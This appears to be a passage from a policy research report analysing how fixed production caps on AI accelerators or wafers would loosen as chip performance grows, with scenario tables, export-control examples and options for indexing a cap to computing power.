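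Operators could use colder water, but chilling it takes electricity. Chipmakers could cut cooling channels into the silicon or run stacked dies at lower clock speeds, and they expect to find some solution. TweakTown's *Future of next-gen HBM* reports that KAIST, a Korean research university, projects 15,000-watt accelerators by 2038. Power per accelerator would then grow 17–19% a year from Rubin's level, slower than in the recent past.

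The electricity supply may constrain buyers sooner. NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubins in a 100-megawatt site works out to 2,500 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. If Rubin draws 1,800 watts, that leaves a plausible 700 for everything else. At 2,300 watts, only 200 would be left, so the GPUs would have to run below their maximum power. For an operator with a fixed power supply, doubling both the speed and the power draw of each accelerator gains nothing, because the site would hold half as many.

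### Announced products to 2028

NVIDIA plans a new architecture about every two years and an update every year, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). TweakTown cites a DigiTimes report that NVIDIA's Feynman architecture will enter mass production in the second half of 2028. That fits TSMC's schedule, though TSMC's A16 process has already slipped from 2026 to 2027.

If Feynman were a Rubin design moved to A16, its transistors would be 1.18 to 1.22 times as dense and could run 13–20% faster at the same power per transistor. A wafer of Feynmans would then provide 1.34 to 1.47 times the 16-bit compute of a wafer of Rubins, or 16–21% more each year. This is close to the 19% a year since the H100, so the announced plans don't imply a sudden slowdown in the growth of compute per wafer.

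The roadmap is less informative about growth per accelerator, because that depends on how many dies NVIDIA stacks. NVIDIA also plans to connect more accelerators together. Jon Peddie Research lists a Feynman system, NVL1152, with eight times as many GPUs as the 144-GPU rack. Larger systems could raise usable compute without changing peak compute per accelerator or per wafer.

AMD's next generation, the MI500, is due in the second half of 2027, according to Wccftech. AMD already builds its accelerators from many small dies on top of base dies, so it has less to learn about stacking than NVIDIA. Google usually presents a TPU only in the year it ships, so its plans for 2028 are unclear.

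### Ranges for growth to 2030

Whether a limit slows growth per wafer depends on whether it affects the silicon itself or only how much silicon fits into one package.

| Limit | Slows growth per accelerator | Slows growth per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Reticle limit and High-NA field | Yes | No |
| Package size and warping | Yes | No |
| Total heat per package | Yes | No |
| Heat per cm² | Yes | Yes, through lower clock speeds |
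| Transistor density, including memory cells | Yes | Yes |
| Shortest usable number format | Yes | Yes |

The next table applies this to the four years from Rubin to 2030, assuming constant yields. Package power starts at 1,800 watts and rises with the amount of arithmetic hardware in the package.

| Case | Per wafer, 16-bit | Per wafer, TPP | Per accelerator, 16-bit | Per accelerator, TPP | Power per package in 2030 |
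|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% a year | 8% | 8% | 8% | 2,100 W |
| Middle | 15% | 15% | 37% | 37% | 5,100 W |
| High | 30% | 44% | 55% | 72% | 7,500 W |

The low case assumes that TSMC's later processes are late or too expensive, so leading accelerators still use A16 in 2030 and have two compute dies each. The gains from A16 would be spread over four years instead of two. A16's delay shows that this could happen, but the low case would also require all the major designers to fail at building larger packages.

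In the middle case, accelerators move to A12, which is A14 with the power wiring on the back. TSMC has not given figures for A12, so the calculation uses the low end of the range for the gain from the same change between N2P and A16 as an estimate. Compute per wafer would rise 1.77-fold. Packages would have four dies by 2030, three years after the cancelled Rubin Ultra was due, and compute per accelerator would rise 3.5-fold.

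The high case uses the upper end of TSMC's ranges and moves the cache to base dies on wafers that the cap doesn't count. For TPP, it adds another 50% gain in 4-bit speed like the B300's. TPP then grows 44% a year per wafer and 72% per accelerator, almost exactly the rates from the H100 to Rubin. Growth would therefore continue at the recent pace only if nearly everything went right.

TSMC's ten-die package could in principle push growth per accelerator above the high case. But ten dies at Rubin's 900 watts each would draw 9,000 watts even if the dies themselves did not improve, so heat is likely to prevent this before package size does.

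A shortage of electricity would lower the middle case. Speed per watt rises only about 25% over four years in that case, because it assumes the better transistors are used to run faster clocks. If operators kept clocks at Rubin's level, speed per watt would grow 17–25% a year, but 16-bit compute per wafer would grow only 9–10% a year.

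## How fast a fixed cap on units or wafers would loosen

The claim that a cap on accelerators or wafers loosens over time rests on a short argument:

1. The cap fixes how many accelerators or wafers companies may produce each year.
2. The computing power of each accelerator or wafer keeps growing.
3. Companies use their whole quota for the best product available.
4. So the computing power they may produce each year grows as fast as the best product improves.

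As a formula, this is

C(t) = N × P0 × (1 + g)^t

where C(t) is the computing power allowed in year t, N is the number of accelerators or wafers in the quota, P0 is the computing power of each one at the start, and g is the erosion rate.

The table applies the formula to a unit cap of one million accelerators a year and a wafer cap of 50,000 wafers a year. It starts from Rubin and uses the average growth rates from the V100 to Rubin. At the yields assumed earlier, 50,000 wafers are enough for about 1.03 million Rubins, so the two caps initially allow almost the same number of chips. Both caps are strict. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) puts TSMC's 3 nm capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month, enough to process the whole annual quota in about nine days.

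| Cap | Measure | Growth per year | Start (million H100-equivalents) | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Five-year multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 wafers | 16-bit | 36% | 4.2 | 5.7 | 10 | 19 | 90 | 4.7 |
| 50,000 wafers | TPP | 48% | 9.1 | 13 | 30 | 65 | 460 | 7.1 |
| 1 million accelerators | 16-bit | 47% | 4.0 | 5.9 | 13 | 28 | 190 | 6.9 |
| 1 million accelerators | TPP | 60% | 8.8 | 14 | 36 | 93 | 970 | 10.5 |

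The ten-year figures show what compounding does and are not forecasts. In the last row, a single accelerator would have to match 970 H100s.

Growth will probably be slower than this, at least per wafer. The next table uses the low and middle cases for growth to 2030, in which 16-bit speed and TPP grow at the same rate.

| Case | Growth per year | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
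| Low, either cap | 8% | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| Middle, wafer cap | 15% | 1.2× | 1.5× | 2.0× | 4.0× |
| Middle, unit cap | 37% | 1.4× | 2.6× | 4.8× | 23× |

The growth rate matters most for a cap that starts with a deep cut. If an agreement cut yearly production of accelerators or wafers to a tenth, the computing power produced each year would return to its old level after ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the yearly growth in computing power per accelerator or wafer. That is 4.9 years at 60% growth, 7.5 years at 36%, 16 years at 15% and 30 years at 8%.

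### Is the number really fixed?

Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to adjust their quotas in response to risk assessments, demand, geopolitical stability and existing stockpiles. If governments lowered the quota every year, permitted computing power would grow more slowly than the formula predicts, or not at all.

The same proposal also has a gap that works in the other direction, because it covers only "high-performance AI chips", which governments would define by a threshold such as compute density or memory bandwidth. A company could make as many chips as it liked just below the threshold, and they would not count toward the quota.

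### Improvements arrive in steps

A yearly growth rate smooths over long flat periods and sudden jumps. Epoch AI estimates sales by model and quarter, which lets us calculate how quickly a new generation took over NVIDIA's sales. The table includes NVIDIA's weaker export versions.

| New generation | First quarter shown | Share of NVIDIA's accelerators in that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later |
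|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200, H800) | Q4 2022 | 19% | 42% | 67% | 79% |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Q4 2024 | 17% | 43% | 63% | 86% |

Both changeovers took about a year, with roughly a year of little change between them. In the last quarter of 2023, the average NVIDIA accelerator sold had 0.96 times the 8-bit speed of an H100. By the third quarter of 2024 this had fallen to 0.78, because NVIDIA was selling more H20s, a weaker chip made for China. A year later it was 2.3. A regulator who checked a unit cap in late 2024 would have concluded that it was getting tighter, but by the third quarter of 2025 it would have loosened almost threefold.

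The move from Blackwell to Rubin is under way, but NVIDIA had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect Blackwell to outsell Rubin this year. If a unit cap took effect now, most of Rubin's gain in compute per chip would therefore still be to come.

The size of a step is also hard to predict. In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025) predicted that Rubin would reach 6,000 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, six times the H100's speed, with a factor of 2.4 from more silicon and 2.5 from more performance per unit of area. Rubin reached 4,000, with a factor of two from each. But by TPP it is 8.8 times as fast as the H100, while the forecast implied about six times, assuming the ratio between number formats that was usual then. A quota based on this forecast would have been too strict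 by 16-bit speed and too loose by TPP.

### Do companies switch to the best product?

Chipmakers mostly move to newer processes and products even without a cap. All the main accelerator families are moving to TSMC's 3 nm processes in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. Spending on older products can also fall quickly. Quarterly spending on H100s and H200s fell from $3.3 billion to $0.6 billion between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*.

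NVIDIA's sales come close to a natural experiment on a unit cap. The company sold about 1.07 million accelerators in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, but their combined computing power rose from 0.83 million to 2.37 million H100-equivalents. A unit cap at the 2024 level would not have limited this increase, but a cap on dies or wafers would have, because the 2025 accelerators contained about 80% more processor dies.

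Across all the designers Epoch AI tracks, the average accelerator was equivalent to 0.53 H100s in early 2024 and 1.44 in the third quarter of 2025. It grew 95% a year, faster than any of the long-run rates for the best products. The period includes the whole changeover to Blackwell, and weak chips were also dropping out. In early 2024, Google's TPU v5e and Amazon's first Trainium made up 38% of all accelerators sold, and each was equivalent to about a fifth of an H100. By the third quarter of 2025, neither appeared in the sales estimates.

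More of this catching up is possible. If all 2.7 million accelerators sold in that quarter had been B300s, they would have provided 6.8 million H100-equivalents instead of 3.9 million. A cap fixed at that number of units would therefore have allowed quarterly compute sales to grow by 75% without any chip better than the B300.

Companies had reasons not to do this. A B300 costs about $43,000 and is only 3.7 times as fast as a Trainium2, which costs Amazon about $4,000, so Amazon gets more peak speed for its money from Trainium2. Under a quota, Amazon would also have to consider that each Trainium2 uses up quota that could go to a faster chip. Huawei couldn't make a B300 at all. The 75% is therefore an upper limit on a one-time gain, which would come on top of the yearly erosion rate.

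### Yearly production and the installed stock

A production cap limits the accelerators made each year, but AI companies can use all the accelerators that still work. If every accelerator retires after six years, the installed stock is the sum of six years of production:

stock(t) = C(t) + C(t−1) + … + C(t−5)

Under a unit cap of one million a year, the number of accelerators in use would level off at six million. Their total computing power would keep growing, because each year's new accelerators would be faster than the ones they replaced.

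The stock grows even under a perfect compute cap if production was rising quickly beforehand. If production had been growing 2.5-fold a year and the last year's production is set to 1, the five years before it contributed 0.4, 0.16, 0.064, 0.026 and 0.010, so the stock is 1.66. If a cap then freezes the count at the last year's level and g is 48%, the first year under the cap adds 1.48 and retires 0.01, which raises the stock to 3.13, or 1.9 times what it was.

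| Growth in permitted production | Stock after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (compute cap) | 1.6× | 2.7× | 3.6× | 3.6× |
| 15% | 1.7× | 3.3× | 5.3× | 11× |
| 36% | 1.8× | 4.4× | 8.9× | 41× |
| 48% | 1.9× | 5.1× | 12× | 85× |
| 60% | 2.0× | 5.9× | 16× | 170× |

At 48% growth, yearly production rises sevenfold in five years, but the stock rises twelvefold. After that, both grow at the same rate. To hold the stock at its present level, a government would have to cut production far below the previous year's figure.

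The assumed growth before the cap is realistic. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and newly installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Six years is a guess at how long accelerators last. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* puts their life at "only a few years", and Epoch AI describes the figure as controversial. If they lasted four years instead of six, the long-run stock of compute would be a third smaller under a compute cap, but only 13% smaller under a fixed cap on units or wafers if the compute from each grew 48% a year. The the second reduction is smaller because old accelerators contribute little when new ones are much better. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA chip production* shows this for the uncapped market, where a generation tends to fall below half of all NVIDIA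 computing power about four years after its introduction.

Owners usually retire a working accelerator when its electricity and space would earn more with a newer one. Under a cap, new accelerators would be scarcer, so owners would keep old ones longer. Something similar is already happening. Chiam and colleagues report that rental prices are rising even for older Hopper GPUs.

Buyers might also stock up before a cap took effect. The United States restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory from the end of December 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, buyers other than the four largest US designers took 36% of the world's supply in the quarter before the restriction and 15% in the quarter after. Samsung alone may have sent about 7 million memory stacks to Chinese companies that December. If a production cap were announced a year ahead, the stock when it began would probably be larger than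 the table assumes.

### How designers and factories would respond

Past growth rates come from a market where companies could make more accelerators whenever they had enough wafers, memory and buyers. A cap would change which improvements are worth making.

Under a unit cap, companies would put more silicon into each package. If packages went from two dies to ten in five years, as TSMC's packaging plans would allow, and each die improved 15% a year, computing power per accelerator would rise tenfold, or 59% a year. In the past, it has grown 42–47% a year at 16-bit precision. If packages went to only four dies in those five years, which would be easier to cool, growth would be 32% a year.

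Under a wafer cap, companies would instead try to get more from each wafer. Suppose that over five years:

- better yields and more salvage raise the number of sellable dies per wafer from 42 to 55;
- designers move the cache to base dies on older wafers that the cap doesn't cover, which makes room for 43% more arithmetic;
- newer nodes and designs add 15% a year.

Computing power per wafer would then rise 3.8-fold, or 30% a year, compared with 19% a year at 16 bits since the H100. The gains from yield and from moving the cache come only once, so growth would fall back towards 15% a year afterwards.

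Companies could also save wafers elsewhere in the rack. Chiam and colleagues note that Rubin racks use 3 nm silicon for ordinary processors and network switches as well as for GPUs. If those wafers counted towards the quota, NVIDIA would have a reason to make some of the processors and switches on an older process.

A cap could also slow the growth in computing power per chip or wafer. NVIDIA would have to spread the cost of each new design over fewer accelerators, and TSMC would have less reason to build factories for the next node. Both might spend less on research or introduce new generations less often. If growth fell to 8% a year, the computing power allowed under the cap would rise by only about half in five years.

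This slowdown would probably take years to appear, because the processes TSMC plans up to 2029 are already well advanced. Scarcity would raise the price of each accelerator, which would make up for some of the lost sales, and phone makers would still help pay for new nodes. The incentives to build larger packages or improve yields would take effect immediately. Growth is therefore more likely to exceed its past rate in the first few years of a cap, and more likely to slow later.

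A government could also slow progress directly. Article VIII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research into better fabrication and into the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. If that worked, growth would eventually come only from better yields, larger packages and designs that already existed. But a ban on research is much harder to verify than a count of wafers.

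However, AI could make chips more efficient by helping to design them. Dean expected only a small effect by 2027, with the average chip 2.4 times as efficient as the H100 instead of 2.2 times.

### A cap on all leading-edge wafers

A wafer cap is simplest to enforce if it covers every wafer on the most advanced nodes, whatever the wafer is for. But such a cap might not limit AI at all for several years. Epoch AI first estimated that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's 3 nm to 5 nm wafers in 2025, and later revised the figure to about 10%.

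If governments had frozen the total at its 2025 level, AI companies could have outbid phone makers for wafers. Raising their share from 12% to 60% would give them five times as many wafers. Combined with 36% annual growth in computing power per wafer, this would increase AI computing power 23-fold over five years, or 88% a year.

The same four companies used more than 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging. A cap on either would have affected AI almost immediately.

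The share of wafers that AI could still take from other products is shrinking quickly, at least at 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers and exclude the 5 nm family, so they aren't directly comparable with the 12%. If a cap froze 3 nm production at its 2027 level, AI companies could get at most 16% more 3 nm wafers by displacing everyone else. As recently as April 2025, Dean thought AI chips would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity by 2027, even if their production doubled every year.

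Chiam and colleagues also calculate that shifting a quarter of the 437,000 smartphone wafers planned at 3 nm for 2026 to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubins, given enough memory and packaging. That is six or seven Rubins per wafer, compared with the 21 assumed here. They may be counting the other 3 nm chips that each Rubin needs and assuming lower yields. If their ratio is right, 50,000 wafers would produce about 320,000 Rubins instead of a million. The wafer cap would allow much less compute at first, but it would loosen at the same rate as long as the ratio stayed constant.

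### Growth with and without a cap

Even a cap that loosens by 60% a year would greatly slow growth compared with the current trend. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Five more years at 2.5-fold would multiply yearly production by 98. Under the caps in the first table, yearly production would rise between 4.7-fold and 10.5-fold over the same period, leaving it at 5–11% of what it would be without a cap.

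The whole difference comes from the number of accelerators or wafers, because better products add computing power with or without a cap. How much a cap achieves therefore depends on how fast that number would otherwise have grown, and the estimates vary:

| Estimate | What it counts | Growth in the count per year | Growth in computing power of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Accelerators | 1.6× | 1.6× | 2.5× |
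| Dean, forecast for 2025–2027 | Silicon area | 1.65× | 1.35× | 2.25× |
| Calculated from Epoch AI's sales estimates, early 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | Accelerators | 1.34× | 1.95× | 2.6× |

In the sales data, most of the growth in computing power came from better accelerators. If a cap had frozen unit sales at their early 2024 level and the product mix had still changed as it did, the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025 would have been 65% of the actual figure.

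The 2.5-fold trend may not last either. Epoch AI sees signs of slower growth since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC can't add enough 3 nm capacity to meet demand for the next two years because it first has to build more cleanroom space. Dean expected wafer shortages to slow the growth in AI silicon to about 25% a year after 2027. At that rate, without a cap, the industry would use three times as many wafers after five years. Freezing the number of wafers would then leave about a third of the computing power that companies would otherwise have produced, instead of a twentieth.

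## Existing and proposed rules that count chips, and how to index a cap

No law or treaty limits how many AI chips the world may produce, but some US export rules limit how many a country, company or data centre may receive. Better chips affect those limits much as they would affect a production cap. The table converts several such limits, including some that never took effect, into numbers of NVIDIA accelerators from three generations.

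| Rule or draft | Date | Status | Limit (millions of TPP) | In H100s | In B300s | In Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework, per middle-tier country through 2027 | January 2025 | Rescinded November 2026 | 790 | 49,900 | 13,200 | 5,600 |
| AI Diffusion Framework, per approved company, end of 2025 | January 2025 | Rescinded November 2026 | 1,583 | 100,000 | 26,400 | 11,300 |
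| AI Diffusion Framework, per approved company, end of 2027 | January 2025 | Rescinded November 2026 | 5,066 | 320,000 | 84,400 | 36,200 |
| Treaty draft, largest unmonitored cluster | November 2025 | Draft | 0.25 | 16 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| H200 exports to China, estimated total | January 2026 | Took effect | 13,457 | 850,000 | 224,000 | 96,000 |
| Draft export rule, limit of lowest tier | March 2026 | Withdrawn | 60 | 3,790 | 1,000 | 430 |
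| Draft export rule, start of highest tier | March 2026 | Withdrawn | 12,000 | 758,000 | 200,000 | 85,700 |
| Data centres serving Chinese companies | November 2026 | Took effect | 12 | 758 | 200 | 86 |

Each row stands for a fixed amount of computing power, so better chips reduce the number of accelerators it allows.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) came out in the last days of the Biden administration. Close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could buy practically none. Most other countries, in a middle tier, got an allocation measured in TPP. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts this allocation at 49,901 H100-equivalents per country in total through 2027. A country that used up its allocation in 2025 would have had to wait until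 after 2027 for more, apart from small orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents, which didn't count toward the allocation.

CSIS calculated that a cap equal to 50,000 H100s would allow about 22,000 B200s, 13,200 GB300s, or 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027. With Rubin, the number fell to 5,600 a year earlier than that. The permitted computing power stayed the same, so the cap became more restrictive, as CSIS describes it, only relative to countries without a cap.

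Companies from middle-tier countries that met strict security requirements would have had their own limit. According to CSIS, it was about 100,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, 270,000 a year later and 320,000 the year after that, an average increase of 79% a year. According to the law firm Steptoe, the aim was to keep these countries at least twelve months, or one chip generation, behind the frontier. Better chips alone would have accounted for most of the first increase. The 2025 limit was enough for 26,400 B300s and the 2026 limit for 30,500 Rubins, which is 16% more accelerators with 2.7 times the total computing power.

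The framework also set some limits as percentages. An approved US company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Percentage limits need no index, because they rise with the company's total computing power.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations only in November 2026.

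### H200 exports tied to US sales

Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming a refusal. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports of each product may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to US customers since launch.

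The rule's introduction applies the 50% quota to the number of products shipped, while its binding text applies it to their total TPP. Both methods give the same result for a single model, because every chip of that model has the same TPP. If exporters could pool several models, counting products would let them fill the quota with the strongest ones.

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to US customers, so China could buy up to 850,000. That limit will hardly grow, because US buyers have moved on to newer chips. Actual sales to China could be much lower, since its government has discouraged purchases.

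But the limit could jump if the US government applied the same formula to a newer chip. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, calculates that 50% of GB300 sales could amount to 2.5 million chips in 2027. Those chips would have about 11 times the combined TPP of 850,000 H200s.

A reported plan would also limit each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, or about 1.2 billion TPP. Eleven companies could then use up nearly all of the 850,000. A limit on the number of chips of one named model works like a compute cap, but only while the rule names the same model. If officials later replaced "H200" with "Rubin" and kept the number, each company could buy 8.8 times as much TPP. Companies might also try to get around the per-company limit by setting up subsidiaries, which Steptoe says Chinese firms have done under other export rules.

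### A threshold that follows China's own chips

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in August 2025. The United States would sell China only chips slightly better than the best China can make in commercial quantities. US intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year, and the Commerce Department would set the threshold in TPP, performance density (roughly, TPP per unit of die area), interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

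This threshold would rise with Huawei's progress but not with NVIDIA's. Huawei's roadmap implies a TPP of about 32,000 for the Ascend 970 in 2028. If Huawei delivers the chip in volume, the threshold would rise above the 21,000 in the January 2026 rule.

The committee also wanted to limit China's total computing power, including chips made in China, to 10% of the US total, to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". This limit would not stop growth, because it would rise as fast as US computing power, which CNAS estimates has historically grown about threefold a year.

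An index like this also depends on estimates that can differ widely. The committee's letter cites a US government projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 that year, although many of those chips probably contained dies from TSMC.

### Rules from 2026 that count computing power

In March 2026, the US government considered a worldwide licensing system tiered by order size. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a light procedure for orders below 1,000 GB300s or equivalent computing capacity. Orders above 200,000 would have required security guarantees from the buyer's government and investment in the US AI sector. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after Bloomberg reported on it.

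The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Linked data centres that share work count as one.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals exactly 200 B300s. A rack of 72 Rubins has 10.1 million TPP, so a data centre would cross the threshold with its second rack. If TPP per accelerator grew 37% a year, as in the middle case for growth to 2030, 18 accelerators would reach the threshold by 2031. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold a key issue for industry to raise before the comment period ends in January 2027.

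Thresholds for individual chips age in the same way. The GAIN AI Act, a US bill, would make chipmakers meet domestic demand before exporting any chip with a TPP above 4,800. Every NVIDIA flagship since the A100 in 2020 has exceeded that.

### The treaty draft

Article VI of the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of AI chip production. Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and monitoring would cover memory, processor dies, testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring isn't possible, production of AI chips would stop. The article sets no numerical cap, so better chips can't weaken it, but monitored production can grow without limit.

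The draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any individual would spend. Two Rubins now exceed the limit, and they cost about $110,000 by Morgan Stanley's estimate. A fixed limit in TPP therefore covers smaller and smaller buyers as computing power gets cheaper. The draft allows the limit to be changed, and it mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit, which would cover those buyers even sooner.

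### Five years under each index

Earlier arms treaties also had to choose what to count. Scher and colleagues mention that SALT I (1972) froze the number of missile launchers, while START I (1991) limited missiles and bombers to 1,600 in total and the warheads on them to 6,000. One missile can carry several warheads, much as one package can hold several dies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, which is closer to capping compute than to counting chips.

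For AI chips, suppose an agreement starts with a production limit of one million accelerators a year, all of them Rubins. Together they have 140 billion TPP. The regulators expect TPP per accelerator to grow 37% a year and can choose between several methods:

- **Count in TPP.** The limit stays at 140 billion TPP, and companies may produce as many accelerators as fit.
- **Shrink the number.** The limit falls by 27% every year, because 1 ÷ 1.37 is 0.73.
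- **Weight each model.** Every model gets a factor that determines how much of the quota it uses. Here the factor is √(TPP × memory bandwidth), with both measured relative to Rubin, and bandwidth per accelerator grows 30% a year.
- **Review the number.** Every two years, regulators reset the number of accelerators so that the newest model again adds up to 140 billion TPP.

If the weighting factor used only TPP, weighting would give the same results as counting in TPP. Both tables give the permitted computing power in millions of Rubin-equivalents, measured by TPP. The last row of each combines the 27% shrink with a review every two years. In the first table, TPP per accelerator grows 60% a year, the average from the V100 to Rubin.

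| Method, at 60% growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Accelerators allowed in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No index | 1.60 | 2.56 | 4.10 | 6.55 | 10.49 | 1,000,000 |
| Count in TPP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95,000 |
| Shrink by 27% a year | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 2.17 | 207,000 |
| Weight by TPP and bandwidth | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.68 | 160,000 |
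| Review every two years | 1.60 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 153,000 |
| Shrink and review | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.17 | 111,000 |

In the second table, TPP per accelerator grows only 8% a year, as in the low case for growth to 2030.

| Method, at 8% growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Accelerators allowed in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No index | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1,000,000 |
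| Count in TPP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 681,000 |
| Shrink by 27% a year | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 207,000 |
| Weight by TPP and bandwidth | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 428,000 |
| Review every two years | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 735,000 |
| Shrink and review | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 537,000 |

Counting in TPP is the only method that keeps permitted computing power at the starting level in both tables. A shrinking number depends on a forecast of growth, and any error in the forecast compounds:

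permitted computing power = starting level × ((1 + actual growth) ÷ (1 + assumed growth))^years

After five years, the shrinking limit allows 2.2 times the intended computing power in one case and 30% of it in the other. A limit without an index would allow 10.5 times the intended amount.

Weighting a cap by both measures holds neither constant. At 60% growth, permitted TPP rises by 68% over five years, while the accelerators' total memory bandwidth falls by 40%. At 8% growth, TPP falls by 37% and total bandwidth rises by 59%.

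Chips improve in steps, so permitted computing power would vary more under a shrinking cap than the tables suggest. If a new generation arrived every two years and growth averaged exactly 37% a year, permitted computing power would fall to 73% of the intended level in the year without a new chip and recover in the next.

### Gaming TPP

Companies design chips around performance limits. NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with US export rules and gave it slightly more memory than the H100 (ITIF, 2025).

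Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under a threshold for individual chips, below which exporters could sell any number. A cap on total TPP has no such threshold, so even a weaker chip uses up part of the quota. Companies could still lower a chip's TPP by giving up a number format that few customers need. The TPP of AMD's MI355X would drop from about 60,400 to 40,400 if AMD disabled its fast 6-bit arithmetic, and AMD could then make about 50% more of them under the same cap. A regulator would therefore have to rate chips by what their hardware can do, in case a later software update restored the format.

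TPP also ignores memory, which is harder to fix. Epoch AI's index puts a GB300's capacity for agentic inference at about 25 times an H100's, but its TPP is only 3.8 times as high. Replacing H100s with GB300s under a constant TPP cap would therefore raise this capacity 6.6-fold. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that exporting the maximum number of H200s would raise China's total processing power by over 250%, and its inference capacity by even more because of the chips' memory.

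Scher and colleagues think that memory matters less overall than operations per second. That is reasonable for training but much less so for inference. A government that mainly wants to limit training could use TPP alone. One that also wants to limit how many AI agents companies can run would need a second measure.

The second measure could be a separate limit, as in the January 2026 rule, or part of a weighting factor. A single factor can give absurd results for unusual designs. Cerebras's WSE-3 has less than twice Rubin's TPP but about a thousand times its memory bandwidth, so under the example formula it would count as more than 40 Rubins. Two separate caps, one on total TPP and one on total memory bandwidth, would avoid the need to choose weights. But the WSE-3 would use up a bandwidth cap even faster, so it would probably need its own rule.

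### Ease of counting and accuracy

Accelerators and wafers are easier to count than computing power, and a simple count leaves less room for dispute. But inspectors can calculate computing power without measuring every chip, by counting the accelerators of each model and multiplying by a total processing performance (TPP) that a laboratory has confirmed once for that model. Epoch AI's price study covered three years of sales with only 24 models.

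The United States already requires most of this work for exports to China. Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter must report each product's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and power, and explain any change since launch. An independent US laboratory then tests a sample from every shipment. CNAS and McGuire both doubt that the government can enforce the rule, but neither argues that laboratories can't measure TPP. Their main concerns are who uses the chips in China and whether exports reduce US supply.

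The extra effort removes a much larger error than any likely miscount. If inspectors overlooked 5% of all accelerators, production would exceed the limit by about 5% under either a unit cap or a compute cap. If chips improved by 60% in a year and a unit cap wasn't adjusted, it would allow 60% more compute than intended.

A cap counted in TPP works less well if a country won't let inspectors examine its chips, or if a maker such as Cerebras publishes no dense rating. A shrinking cap on wafers might then be the best option. Growth per wafer is also somewhat easier to predict than growth per accelerator, because putting more dies into a package doesn't raise it. Suppose regulators assumed 15% annual growth in TPP per wafer and cut the number of wafers by 13% a year. After five years, permitted computing power would be 73% of the starting level if actual growth was 8% a year, and 3.5 times the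 starting level if it was 48%, the average since the V100. The two outcomes differ by a factor of 4.8, compared with 7.1 for a shrinking cap on accelerators.

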